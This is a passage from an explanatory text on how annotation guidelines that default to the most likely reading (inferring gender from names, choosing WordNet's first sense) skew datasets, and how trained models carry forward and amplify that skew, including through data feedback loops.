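One passage, for instance, described Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt as the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, the 36th US president, and said where "she" worked. With everything hidden, the passage described M. Booth as the younger sibling of T. Schneider, the 36th president, and said where "they" worked. The most informative version hid everything except the pronouns. Because it kept "she", a worker could still reason that "she" was unlikely to be the president and so must be Booth. Only a stereotype, or knowledge of who has been president, supports that inference.

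Workers chose the right name significantly less often when the pronouns were neutral, and names also affected accuracy. Gendered nouns and titles had no significant effect, but only 49% of the passages contained a gendered noun and only 3% a title, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of titles. When the pronouns were neutral, keeping or removing the other gender information made practically no difference, because workers had no gendered pronoun to match it to.

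Cao and Daumé read the drop in accuracy as evidence that stereotypes play the largest part in annotators' decisions, but it supports the more modest conclusion that annotators use gender of some kind to match pronouns to people. In an unaltered passage, much of this involves matching "she" to a name like "Rebekah", which is usually a sound inference. Unfamiliar pronouns such as "xey" may also have made the task harder for reasons unrelated to gender, although the instructions prepared annotators for them. Cao and Daumé treat the effect as an upper bound, since a writer using names that did not indicate gender would probably have repeated "Booth" instead of relying on "they".

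Workers were more confident when they were more accurate, so they had a reasonable sense of when they were guessing. That is more encouraging than the case of the German annotators who were very certain of answers that everyone else rejected. But annotators rarely record such doubts as a label. Webster and colleagues gave GAP's annotators a "not sure" option, but they agreed on it for only 14 of 8,604 passages. A linguist who checked 30 examples judged one of them truly ambiguous. At that rate, almost 300 passages in the whole set would be ambiguous, though a single case is weak evidence for a rate.

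### Translators who have to choose

"Taylor is an engineer" doesn't specify Taylor's gender. German grammar normally makes the translator choose between "Ingenieur" for a man and "Ingenieurin" for a woman. The inclusive form "Ingenieur\*in" exists but is less common. When nobody knows the gender, translators often use the masculine form by convention, so the German sentence describes Taylor as a man.

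Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, measured how often the data that train translation systems contain a gender without support in the English sentence. They used English sentences paired with French, German and Spanish translations, taken from film and television subtitles and from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Their software looked for pairs with a likely name in English, no form of "he" or "she", and gendered words attached to the name in the translation. They then checked samples of 100 pairs to see whether the gendered words could plausibly refer to the named person. Multiplying the two results gives a rough estimate of how often a named person receives a gender that no English pronoun supplied:

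| Source and language | Pairs the software found | Of these, gendered words refer to the named person | Estimated share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, French | 22.5% | 29% | 6.5% |
| Subtitles, German | 4.2% | 32% | 1.3% |
| Subtitles, Spanish | 9.2% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Parliament, French | 28.4% | 21% | 6.0% |
| Parliament, German | 17.7% | 22% | 3.9% |
| Parliament, Spanish | 15.2% | 29% | 4.4% |

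The first column exaggerates the problem, partly because the software mistook countries and organisations for people. The last column is more realistic, but the samples are so small that the true shares could easily be a third higher or lower. These modest shares still amount to many sentences because the collections are very large. The Spanish subtitles contain 48.3 million pairs, so 1.8% is close to 900,000. A few of these sentences do have a gender cue, because Saunders and Olsen did not filter out English words like "mother", which they found to be rare.

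Most of these translations probably have the right gender. Unlike an annotator who guesses, a subtitler may have seen the film, and a parliamentary translator often knows who is speaking. But a system that receives only the English sentence lacks this evidence. Even correct labels can therefore teach it to guess, because it can reproduce them only by learning which gender usually goes with a name or an occupation.

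When the gendered words in a pair refer to someone or something other than the named person, they add noise to what a system can learn about names. In the English–French subtitles, "John" occurs with masculine words only 2.2 times as often as with feminine ones. Treating all those words as evidence about people called John would imply that nearly a third of them are women.

Even a pronoun in the sentence may not settle a person's gender. Saunders and Olsen point out that "The nurse finished his work" could follow "The technician left early", in which case "his" may refer to the technician. Commas can also be ambiguous. In the subtitle "You're asking me to kill my son, Ruth", Ruth is presumably the listener, but the grammar also allows Ruth to be the son.

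### Names as evidence

There is a reasonable defence for inferring from the name Tom that the person is male, as the Parallel Meaning Bank does. Most English first names belong overwhelmingly to one gender, more so than occupations do. A name like "Mary" can therefore outweigh a male base rate, much as the pronoun "she" does for a surgeon. Ignoring the name would discard the best evidence in the sentence, and in a language that requires a gender it could mean calling Mary "he". Saunders and Olsen report that Jun Wang, Benjamin Rubinstein and Trevor Cohn think machine translation systems should use a person's name to choose a gender when there is no other marker.

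Saunders and Olsen disagree, comparing the practice to assuming that a mechanic is male because most mechanics are. The two inferences are of the same kind but differ greatly in strength, and a guideline can let annotators infer gender from "Mary" without letting them infer it from "Taylor". The actor Taylor Lautner married a woman also named Taylor, who now shares his surname, so even the full name does not distinguish them.

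A serious objection to inferring gender from names is that the evidence is better for some groups than for others. "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Suppose a dataset mentions 900 German women and 100 Italian men called Andrea, with no other cue to their gender. An annotator who always records the more likely gender is right 90% of the time but wrong about every Italian. Associations also change over time, so a name in an old text may mislead a present-day annotator. Many surnames and nicknames do not indicate gender, and some given names, such as "James", are also surnames. Chinese given names often reveal little about gender when written in the Latin alphabet. A project that tests its name list on British or American names will therefore overestimate how well the list works elsewhere.

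Some people, especially non-binary people (those who are not simply men or women), choose a name precisely to avoid associations with gender, so inferring their gender from it fails.

A name is evidence only about the person it belongs to. In the samples that Saunders and Olsen checked, the gendered words probably referred to the named person in fewer than a third of the pairs without an English pronoun. An annotator or program that used the name to choose the gender of nearby words would often be relying on the wrong person's name.

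### People whom neither label fits

When "male" and "female" are the only labels, any label is wrong for a person who is neither. This is true whether annotators choose the most likely label, draw one at random or take a majority vote, and it would be true even if they knew the person well. The finished dataset therefore records no such people, however many appear in the text.

Sometimes the text is clear but the labels cannot record it, as when a writer consistently calls someone "ze". Such cases are almost absent from the standard data. Cao and Daumé searched the thirteen datasets for three families of newer pronouns and found no genuine instance. One "hir" was almost certainly a typo for "his", and several uses of "ey" were contractions of the plural "they" in transcribed speech. GAP considers only "he" and "she" by design. Researchers' assumptions partly explain why such cases are missing.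 Cao and Daumé read 150 papers on language technology that mention gender. Of the 84 they could classify on this point, 78 treated gender as binary. Only 2 of 56 allowed for newer pronouns or for "they" for a specific person.

A single third label would conflate people whose gender is unknown with people who are non-binary. English speakers use "they" for both, but if annotators also had to use one label for both, a non-binary person's known gender would appear to be missing from the data, and a surgeon whom the text mentions only by surname might appear to be non-binary.

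Giving someone a permanent label also assumes that their gender and pronouns never change, but some drag performers go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere. An earlier version of *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of how this assumption could harm a job applicant who has transitioned and changed his pronouns. A program that extracts information from résumés might treat his earlier pronouns as referring to somebody else and miss part of his work experience.

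## How unclear words get their most frequent sense

Annotators who guess a person's gender rely on their own impression of what is common, but for word senses they can consult WordNet, the database that the Parallel Meaning Bank uses. WordNet lists each word's senses roughly in order of frequency, so a guideline to choose the higher-ranked sense in unclear cases is easy to follow and gives every annotator the same answer. The guideline also makes the labels depend on an earlier count of senses in one collection of texts.

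### Where the order comes from

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, each representing one meaning. "Board" belongs to one set with "plank" and to another with "committee". In *A Semantic Concordance* (1993), Miller, Leacock and colleagues describe how the Princeton University group behind WordNet began linking the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in texts from the Brown Corpus to these sets in the early 1990s. Brown University assembled the corpus, about a million words of American writing, in 1963–64. Annotators saw each word in its sentence with a list of its WordNet senses and picked one sense.

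The resulting collection is called SemCor. According to *Unsupervised Acquisition of Predominant Word Senses* (McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues, 2007), it contains 220,000 words from 103 passages of the Brown Corpus and a complete nineteenth-century novel, *The Red Badge of Courage*. About half of the words have sense labels. WordNet's developers counted how often annotators had chosen each sense and numbered the senses from most to least frequent.

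Ordering a word's senses by frequency helps predict which one is meant. Miller, Chodorow and colleagues (1994), in *Using a Semantic Concordance for Sense Identification*, gave every word in each passage the sense it had most often in all the other passages, regardless of context. For words with more than one sense, this matched the annotators' choice 58% of the time, compared with 27% for a random pick. If unclear uses have the same mix of senses as the rest, defaulting to the most frequent sense is wrong for 42% of them. For every 10% of uses that are unclear, this default would then raise the most frequent senses' share of the labels by about four percentage points.

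### When the first sense is not the most frequent

For many words, WordNet's sense order rests on very few examples in SemCor. McCarthy and colleagues found that WordNet listed "an audacious person" as the first sense of "tiger". Each of the word's two senses occurred once in SemCor, and WordNet's software had broken the tie arbitrarily. The noun "crane" did not occur in SemCor at all. In two standard test sets, 13% and 17% of the nouns with several senses occurred in SemCor five times or fewer.

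The order of senses also depends on the kind of text that people counted. The first sense of "star" is the celestial body, but McCarthy and colleagues point out that the celebrity sense is more likely in popular news. They compared each word's most frequent sense in SemCor with its most frequent sense in each of the six documents of the two test sets. The two matched for about 54% of nouns and 44% of verbs, but for 24% of the 54 nouns that appeared at most once in SemCor.

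The documentation for WordNet's *cntlist* (2006), the file that stores the counts, says the counts date from 2001. It warns that the order of the senses has become less reliable and "should not be construed as an accurate indicator of frequency of use". The Parallel Meaning Bank's rule for unclear words therefore depends on an assumption that WordNet's developers reject. The higher-ranked sense will usually still be the more frequent one, but an annotator who applied the rule literally to an unclear "tiger" would record it as a bold person, which hardly anyone would consider the most likely reading.

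### A worked example, and the circle

"The museum has a pike above the door" could refer to a stuffed fish or a weapon. Suppose that a dictionary lists only these two senses, with the fish first, and that a collection contains 1,000 uses of "pike", 800 for the fish and 200 for the weapon. In 15% of each group, the context does not show which sense is meant. Annotators label the clear uses correctly and label the 150 unclear ones with the first sense, the fish.

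| | Actual uses | Clear uses | Labels under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 800 | 680 | 830 |
| Weapon | 200 | 170 | 170 |

Only 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, but the weapon sense has lost 15% of its 200 examples. That percentage depends only on how often uses of the weapon sense are unclear. If 40% of those uses were unclear, the weapon sense would lose 80 examples, however clear the uses of the fish sense were.

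Now suppose somebody uses these labels to update the order of senses. The original order came from counts, the unclear cases were labelled using that order, and those labels now count as evidence for it. The fish sense appears to be 4.9 times as common as the weapon sense, when it is really 4 times as common.

The exaggeration does not grow with each round. If annotators label another 1,000 uses with the same mix, the fish again gets 830 labels, because it is still the first sense. The greater danger is that the order becomes hard to correct. Suppose that the next collection consists of books about medieval life, where the fish accounts for only 45% of the uses and 15% are again unclear. The fish's share of the labels will be

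0.85 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.53

so it stays in first place although the weapon is now more common. With these numbers, a sense that starts in first place keeps its majority as long as it accounts for more than about 41% of actual uses. The mistake about "tiger" would probably not survive a recount. If bold people accounted for 2% of the uses, they would receive about 17% of the labels, and the animal would move to the top.

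The Parallel Meaning Bank's labels have not affected WordNet's sense order, because the counts that set that order have not changed since 2001. A feedback loop would form if a developer worked out the most frequent senses from those labels and used them as the default for further annotation.

A similar circle may have operated earlier, while Princeton was still producing SemCor. It cannot have affected the first annotators much. Miller, Leacock and colleagues report that the annotators' software listed the animal fifth among the senses of "horse", after a carpenter's frame, a chess piece, a piece of gymnastic equipment and heroin. The group later prepared sense lists ordered by the counts from text it had already labelled. If annotators used those lists for the remaining texts, the early counts could have influenced the later ones.

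### Does the order influence annotators?

People may favour a sense because of its place in a list, even without a rule telling them to. Fellbaum, Grabowski and Landes (1997), in *Analysis of a Hand-Tagging Task*, tested this during a paid training session for new SemCor annotators. The 17 participants, all students, labelled 254 words in a 660-word passage of fiction from the Brown Corpus: 88 nouns, 100 verbs, 39 adjectives and 27 adverbs. These words had between 2 and 41 senses, with an average of 6.6. Participants did not label names, function words such as "the", or words with only one sense.

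Each participant received the text and a booklet of WordNet senses. Eight of the booklets listed the senses by frequency, and the other nine listed them in random order. Nobody told the participants about the ordering. They worked independently for four to six hours. Fellbaum and colleagues compared the participants' choices with those of two of the authors, who had years of experience writing dictionaries.

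| | Listed by frequency | Listed at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the experts** | 75.2% | 72.8% |
| when the experts' sense was first | 80.2% | 79% |
| when it was further down | 70.5% | 70% |
| **Participants choosing their group's most popular sense** | 82.5% | 82% |
| when that sense was first | 87% | 85.5% |
| when it was further down | 78% | 79.6% |

The random lists are better evidence of the effect of position, because their first sense is no more likely than any other to be the common one. Agreement with the experts was still nine points higher when the experts' sense came first. This suggests that some people stop reading once they find a sense that seems good enough.

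The number of senses a word has may also explain part of the gap. In a random list, the experts' sense comes first half the time if a word has two senses but only a tenth of the time if it has ten. Words with few senses are therefore overrepresented among the cases where the experts' sense came first, and participants agreed with the experts more often on those words anyway. In the lists ordered by frequency, the position effect was particularly strong for words with eight or more senses, so the number of senses cannot fully explain the effect there. But the first sense in those lists was usually also the most common and the broadest, and participants could have chosen it for any of these reasons.

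Both groups labelled the same words in the same passage, so comparing them isolates the effect of ordering by frequency. The difference of 2.4 percentage points amounts to about six of the 254 words per participant and was statistically significant only for nouns. By the experts' standard, ordering by frequency improved the labels. The experiment does not show that people prefer a sense because it is common, which would require varying frequency while holding position constant. Fellbaum and colleagues do not report how often participants chose the first sense when the experts had chosen another, the error that would inflate the counts of first senses. They also caution against treating the experts' choices as the "right" ones.

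Fellbaum and colleagues offer a stronger interpretation of the results. They think participants with frequency-ordered lists took the first sense that fitted, while those with random lists considered all the senses equally. As support, they note that the random-list group was more confident in its choices despite agreeing less with the experts. But the nine-point gap in that group is hard to explain if its members considered all the senses equally.

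*Annotating WordNet* (Langone, Haskell and Miller, 2004) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that random ordering removes the bias towards the first sense. When their Princeton team labelled the words in WordNet's own definitions, it planned to scramble each word's senses and keep that order fixed while an annotator worked on the word. This is a sensible precaution even if annotators still favour the top sense, because the most common sense is no longer always at the top, so hasty choices do not consistently add to its count.

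Even with a scrambled list, annotators need instructions for cases where the context is insufficient. Langone and colleagues allowed several labels in such cases. Bond Lab's *General Tagging Guidelines*, which draw on instructions from the same project, give separate instructions for different ambiguities. When "striking" could mean either that some women are picketing or that they are beautiful, annotators choose the more appropriate sense and comment that it is hard to tell. When "written" could describe either an action or a quality, they assign no sense and leave the decision to the lexicographers. For a new metaphor that WordNet lacks, they choose the closest literal sense and write "METAPHOR" in the comments. The first and third instructions still produce a single sense, but the comments allow anyone who later counts the senses to find the doubtful cases and exclude them.

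### How far ahead the most frequent sense is

The damage from a default also depends on how a word's uses are split among its senses. SemCor is too small to show this split for words in general, so Kilgarriff (2004) built a mathematical model in *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?* The model treats a word with two senses as two unrelated senses drawn at random from all word senses. It assumes that senses vary in frequency as words do, with a few very common ones and many rare ones.

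If a word with two senses occurs 101 times, those occurrences could split 100 to 1 or 51 to 50 between the senses. One model treats the senses as if they were two separate words and compares how many pairs of words have each combination of frequencies. In the Brown Corpus, 16,278 words occur once and, after some smoothing of the counts, about 11 occur 100 times, which gives nearly 180,000 pairs. Only about 43 words occur 50 times and 42 occur 51 times, which gives about 1,800 pairs. On this model, the 100-to-1 split is 99 times as likely as the 51-to-50 split.

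To find the average share of the more common sense, Kilgarriff adds up all the possible divisions. If V(m) is the number of words that occur m times, the expected share for a word that occurs n times is

Σ V(m) × V(n − m) × m/n ÷ Σ V(m) × V(n − m)

where, for odd n, m runs from (n + 1)/2 to n − 1. The table compares the results with the actual division in SemCor, using word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a much larger collection than Brown.

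| Occurrences of the word | Two senses: SemCor | Two senses: model | Three senses: SemCor | Three senses: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.6% | 83.2% | 64.6% | 58.9% |
| about 25 | 79.8% | 88.9% | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| about 50 | 83.1% | 92.3% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| about 100 | 79.4% | 94.6% | 77.8% | 87.0% |

In both the model and SemCor, the top sense generally has a larger lead in words that occur more often. The exception is the drop for two-sense words with about 100 occurrences, but SemCor has only 16 of these. For a two-sense word with 500 occurrences, the model predicts that the top sense accounts for 97.6% of them. SemCor has too few frequent words to check this, since only 220 occur more than 50 times.

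The leading sense becomes more dominant on average as a collection grows, even though the division between senses need not change for any particular word. Kilgarriff ignores senses that do not occur, so a word that occurs ten times in a small collection, always with the same meaning, does not count as a two-sense word there. In a collection a hundred times larger, the word may occur 1,000 times and have a second meaning once. It then counts as a two-sense word with a division of 999 to 1, whereas the most uneven division possible with ten occurrences is 9 to 1. Larger collections therefore add words whose second sense is extremely rare, which raises the leading sense's average share.

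Defaulting to the first sense therefore gets a smaller share of labels wrong in a large collection. But the second sense, which has only about 12 of the 500 uses in the model's case, still loses the same fraction of its examples.

Kilgarriff suggests why most of SemCor's divisions are more even than the model predicts. The meanings of "generous" in "generous people", "generous helpings" and "generous dispositions" shade into one another, and a lexicographer will make one of them a separate sense only if it is fairly common. "Pike" needs separate senses for the fish and the weapon however rare either is, because neither is a variant of the other. Kilgarriff thinks that confusing senses like those of "pike" probably matters more for the accuracy of language software.

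Annotators will presumably be unsure more often about "generous" than about "pike", since a sentence about a fish usually mentions water, food or fishing. If so, the rule of giving unclear words their most frequent sense applies most often where the senses are close and a wrong label does little harm. Nobody seems to have measured how unclear cases divide between words with close senses and words with distinct ones.

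### Uses with more than one sense

The arithmetic so far assumes that every use has one true sense, even if the annotator cannot tell which. Syllepsis is an exception, as in the sentence about the lost coat and temper. *An analysis of ambiguity in word sense annotations* reports that merging WordNet's senses into broader ones only partly removes the need for multiple labels, so WordNet's fine distinctions don't fully explain that need.

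Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013), in *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, asked untrained annotators to rate how well each dictionary sense fitted a particular use of a word, instead of choosing the best one. Annotators often gave high ratings to several senses, and using broader senses did not solve this problem. Buitelaar, in *A Lexicon for Underspecified Semantic Tagging*, argues that choosing between related senses is sometimes impossible because a word such as "book" expresses several of them at once. In "She finished the heavy book", for example, the word refers to both a text and an object. Buitelaar contrasts this with "bank", whose senses are unrelated, so an annotator does need to choose between them.

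In such a sentence, the higher-ranked sense is correct but incomplete. If annotators always record only that sense, they leave out the lower-ranked one every time. A check that counts wrong labels would not detect this omission.

### Where word senses and gender meet

Labelling a woman as a man misrepresents a social group, whereas labelling a weapon as a fish does not. Defaulting to the most frequent sense usually does harm by removing examples of less frequent meanings, which trained systems already handle poorly. Some words that leave gender open have only one sense. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* explains that "cousin" has a single sense that covers both men and women. A rule for choosing senses therefore cannot cause a cousin to be labelled male, although an annotator who later records the person's gender still might do so.

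"Man" is different because it can mean an adult male or any human being, and only the first sense specifies gender. The writer of "The job gives a man time to think" could have intended either, especially in an older text. If the guideline tells annotators to choose the more frequent sense when a use is unclear, and that sense is the adult male, they will label a statement about workers in general as one about male workers. The rule is about vocabulary, but it has the same result as assuming that an unknown person is a man.

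Early counts from about 80 passages of the Brown Corpus suggest that "adult male" is the more frequent sense of "man". Miller, Leacock and colleagues counted 139 uses of that meaning and 144 of "human being". But the second figure also includes words such as "person", "individual" and "human", so "man" probably accounts for far fewer than 144. The researchers warn that such counts depend heavily on the subject matter of the texts. Few English nouns have both a general and a male sense, but these two meanings were the second and third most frequent noun meanings in those passages.

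## How a trained model passes on and enlarges the skew

A wrong guess about one surgeon's gender affects one item in a dataset, but a model trained on many such guesses may repeat them for every surgeon in the texts it labels, and may enlarge the skew. During training, the model learns which labels usually go with which texts. At prediction time, it normally outputs only the highest-scoring label, which can turn a learned tendency into a uniform answer. Developers may then train another model on that output, which would start from the enlarged skew.

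More than one of these steps can produce the same output. In the earlier example, the most-likely rule labels all 100 engineers as male, although only 80 are men. A model trained on those labels would classify every engineer as male. So would a model trained on everyone's true gender, if it had to give a single answer for each engineer. However, the model trained on correct labels could instead report an 80% probability that an engineer is male, which a developer could use. The model trained on the rule's labels would report a probability close to 100%.

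### Learning from the labels

The evidence that written instructions can affect a model comes from question writing, not from ambiguous text. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 English datasets, mostly of questions written by paid online workers whose instructions included a few sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions shared one wording, as did about 60% of the finished items. In a set of questions about how long events last, "how long" appeared in all three sample questions and in 88% of the test questions.

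To check whether "how long" is simply the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had ten participants write questions for two of the tasks, with and without the samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the instructions included samples and in 38% when they did not. In the other task, the dominant wording, "what is the name", appeared in 32% of the questions with samples and 8% without. The groups were tiny, but the comparison isolates one feature of the instructions.

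Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the datasets. When the training data included only items with the dominant wording, the smaller models scored an average of 56 out of 100 on new items with that wording and 42 on the rest. When it included all the items, the averages were 56 and 52. The largest gain was on a dataset of questions about numbers, where the score on differently worded questions rose from 32 to 79. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger amount of training data. Still, the results suggest that a model performs much better on an uncommon kind of item when its training data includes a reasonable number of examples. The most-likely rule removes only the unclear examples of a rarer reading, so it may do little damage where plenty of clear ones remain.

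No published experiment appears to have varied only the most-likely rule, and without one nobody can say how much of any model's bias comes from the rule. Such an experiment would give two groups of annotators the same texts and the same guideline, except for the sentence about unclear cases, and train identical models on the two sets of labels. It would have to compare the models' probabilities as well as their answers, because the answers might be the same, as with the engineers.

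### Labels and raw text

A model also learns gender and sense frequencies from raw text. Most language models first learn to predict words in enormous text collections (pretraining) and then train on gold labels for a particular task (fine-tuning). Those collections also mention more men than women, so a model can associate engineers with men even if no annotator guessed an engineer's gender, and perfect labels would not necessarily remove the association.

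Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to separate the two influences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to identify people's occupations from online biographies without pronouns. The model recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. They then tried adding random noise to the model before fine-tuning, applying a method for removing gender associations, or skipping pretraining altogether. The differences between men and women in the results hardly changed.

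The fine-tuning data predicted the differences between women's and men's recognition rates much better than the pretrained model's bias did. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

Balancing the fine-tuning data didn't help, even though that data seemed to be the source of the bias. When Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation, the pattern of bias was almost the same as before (correlation 0.94). In another task, flagging toxic comments, they deleted every mention of words such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. This removed the old pattern of bias only when the model had no pretraining. They suspect that RoBERTa had already learned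 from web text to associate such words with abuse.

The share of women in an occupation is probably a proxy for how people write about men and women in that job, which rebalancing does not change. The occupation labels also did not come from annotators following a rule to guess the most likely reading. The experiment supports paying attention to fine-tuning data, but it gives little reason to expect that better labels alone would remove a bias that models also learn from raw text.

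People now often use a language model by describing the task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it, so there is no fine-tuning data to override what the model learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared four models' associations between occupations and gender before and after prompting, and found a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model. They present this as correcting the view, based largely on fine-tuning experiments, that pretraining bias does not carry over.

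### Choosing the top answer

The classic measurement of what happens at prediction time is in *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which used two collections of photographs, imSitu and COCO. For imSitu, a model had to label the activity in a picture and who or what played each part in it, such as a woman as the person cooking. For COCO, it had to label the objects in view and the person's gender. The models scored combinations of labels, so "cooking" could raise the score of "woman" and vice versa, and they output the highest-scoring combination.

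To measure bias, Zhao and colleagues calculated each gender's share of an activity or object:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) ÷ Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of images that combine activity or object o with gender g, and the sum covers both genders. An activity or object leans towards a gender if that gender's share in the training labels is above one half. Bias amplification is that gender's share in the model's predictions for new images minus its share in the training labels, averaged over all activities or objects.

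Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training labels and 16% in the predictions. The paper's abstract gives the same result as a gap between women and men that grows from 33% to 68%. Men's share fell by about half, as it would if an annotator followed the most-likely rule and couldn't make out the cook's gender in half of the pictures. The comparison is loose because a model also makes mistakes in clear cases.

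Cooking is an extreme example. The average amplification was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Amplification was larger where the training labels were already lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects when one gender had at least a 70% share. For example, men made up 88% of the people tuning something in the training labels and 100% in the predictions.

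Zhao and colleagues then changed how the models chose their answers, without retraining them. They required each activity's or object's share of men in the predictions to stay within five percentage points of its share in the training labels:

b* − 0.05 ≤ men ÷ (men + women) ≤ b* + 0.05

where b* is the training share. This is a constraint on the whole set of predictions, since no single picture can satisfy or break it. Trying every combination of answers for thousands of pictures is impractical, so they used a technique called Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the strict limit with a penalty that the program adjusts:

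1. The model picks the highest-scoring answer for each picture.
2. The program counts men and women for each activity. If there are too many women cooking, it raises the penalty on that combination in every picture.
3. The model picks again, with the penalties subtracted from the scores.
4. The program repeats this until all the limits hold, or for at most 100 rounds.

The first answers to change are those where "man" scored almost as well as "woman", as in the joint labelling of voters that Dong and colleagues tested. These are the results on the test images:

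| | Activities: before | Activities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Number outside the limits | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Recognition score | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. But 102 of the 212 activities still exceeded their limits, and the share of men among the people cooking rose only from 16% to 20%. The method also uses the training labels as its target. If annotators had guessed the gender of people they couldn't see clearly, as they apparently did in COCO, the constraints would pull the predictions back towards those guesses even when they were wrong.

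### Problems with measuring amplification

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions and found that this measure can record an increase in bias as a decrease. It classes an object as male-leaning if men appear in more than half of its pictures. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, but COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are 71% of the people overall. Compared with that overall share, ovens lean towards women. The model exaggerated this lean by predicting men with ovens less often, but the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

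The measure also does not show whether the object prediction or the gender prediction is at fault. Men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions. The model could have produced this rise by predicting keyboards too often in pictures of men, or by predicting "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found the second error. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, so the gender predictions caused the rise.

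Wang and Russakovsky therefore proposed two separate scores, one for how far a person's gender skews the object prediction and one for how far the object skews the gender prediction. The difference matters when a picture gives no cue to gender, as they showed by measuring amplification before and after masking the person. The score for objects skewing gender rose from 0.027 on the original pictures to 0.043 with the person partly masked and 0.049 with the person completely masked, while the score for gender skewing objects fell slightly, from about 0.001 to −0.005. With less of the person visible, the model relied more on the surroundings, as annotators seem to do with distant figures on a ski slope. Where nobody needs the information, a simple remedy is to stop predicting gender.

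The COCO model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although men appeared in only 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky raised the score the model needed to predict "man" until the predicted share matched the true one. On the 2017 measure, the change reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the constraints reduced it only to 0.021. This suggests that much of the original amplification came from predicting "man" too often overall. Bias for individual objects may have remained, because the measure averages increases and decreases, which can cancel out, as the errors about engineers and nurses did.

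A more important limitation for annotation is that these measures compare predictions with labels. A model that reproduced annotators' guesses perfectly would therefore show zero amplification, however much those guesses distorted the data.

Researchers are still refining the measures. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) points out that one later measure cannot distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease, and proposes a directional measure for image captions. Other researchers are studying the causes of amplification. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing random noise. By changing only the settings for this process, they could make the same trained model either amplify or reduce a bias. This is good evidence that the way a model produces its output has an effect separate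 from what it learned.

Some recent papers make stronger claims. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that 65.6% of the associations it examined in a medical language model contradicted the model's training text, and concludes that most of the bias originates in the model. But contradicting the text is different from exaggerating its bias, and ClinicalBERT builds on an earlier model trained on other text, which may be the source of some of these associations. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more generally that cleaner data will not be enough, because language models tend to exaggerate the biases in their training data and also have biases that the data lack.

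### When output becomes training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse what happens when a model's labels are used to train later models. In their example, people tag some of their photos by hand and let a model tag others, and a developer later collects all the photos from the internet to train the next model. In each round, the dataset gains m items with human labels and k items with labels from the latest model.

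The outcome depends on calibration, which here means that a model predicts each label about as often as the label occurs in its training data. If the two shares never differ by more than δ, Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias of the predictions can never move further from the original human labels than

(m + k) ÷ m × δ

however many rounds there are. The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does and that the kinds of photo stay the same.

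A simple balance explains the factor. Suppose the model always adds δ to the excess in its training data, and that this excess has settled at some level a. Of each round's new data, the fraction k/(m + k) comes from the model and has an excess of a + δ, while the human labels have none. For a to stay constant,

a = k/(m + k) × (a + δ)

which gives a = kδ/m. The model's own output then has an excess of a + δ, or (m + k)δ/m.

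If the model supplies 80% of the new labels, the factor is 5, and a calibration error of two percentage points can grow to at most ten points. If it supplies half, the factor is 2 and the limit is four points. With no human labels, m is zero and the formula gives no limit. Fresh human labels stabilise the system by diluting the error added in each round.

However, adding human labels only brings the data back towards what humans would have written. If the annotators follow the most-likely rule, their labels already contain the skew, and adding more of them preserves it.

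The error δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of women in healthcare that do not show whether the woman is a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset where two-thirds are nurses. A model that samples, drawing each answer at random in proportion to its probabilities, labels two-thirds of new pictures "nurse", so the dataset keeps its proportions and δ is close to zero. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels every picture "nurse", so δ is 33 percentage points. If that model supplies 80% of the new labels and people correctly label the rest, the share of "nurse" labels in the dataset rises towards 93%, or towards 100% if the model supplies all the new labels.

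Sampling preserves calibration only if the model has learned the right probabilities. Some models that always give their top answer still behave as if they were sampling. This can happen when a model fits its training labels exactly, including the arbitrary ones. Among similar pictures, it has memorised some as doctors and others as nurses, and it gives a new picture the label of the examples that picture most resembles, so its answers keep the mixture of labels. Researchers have observed this in image classifiers, but it is still only a conjecture that this holds in general.

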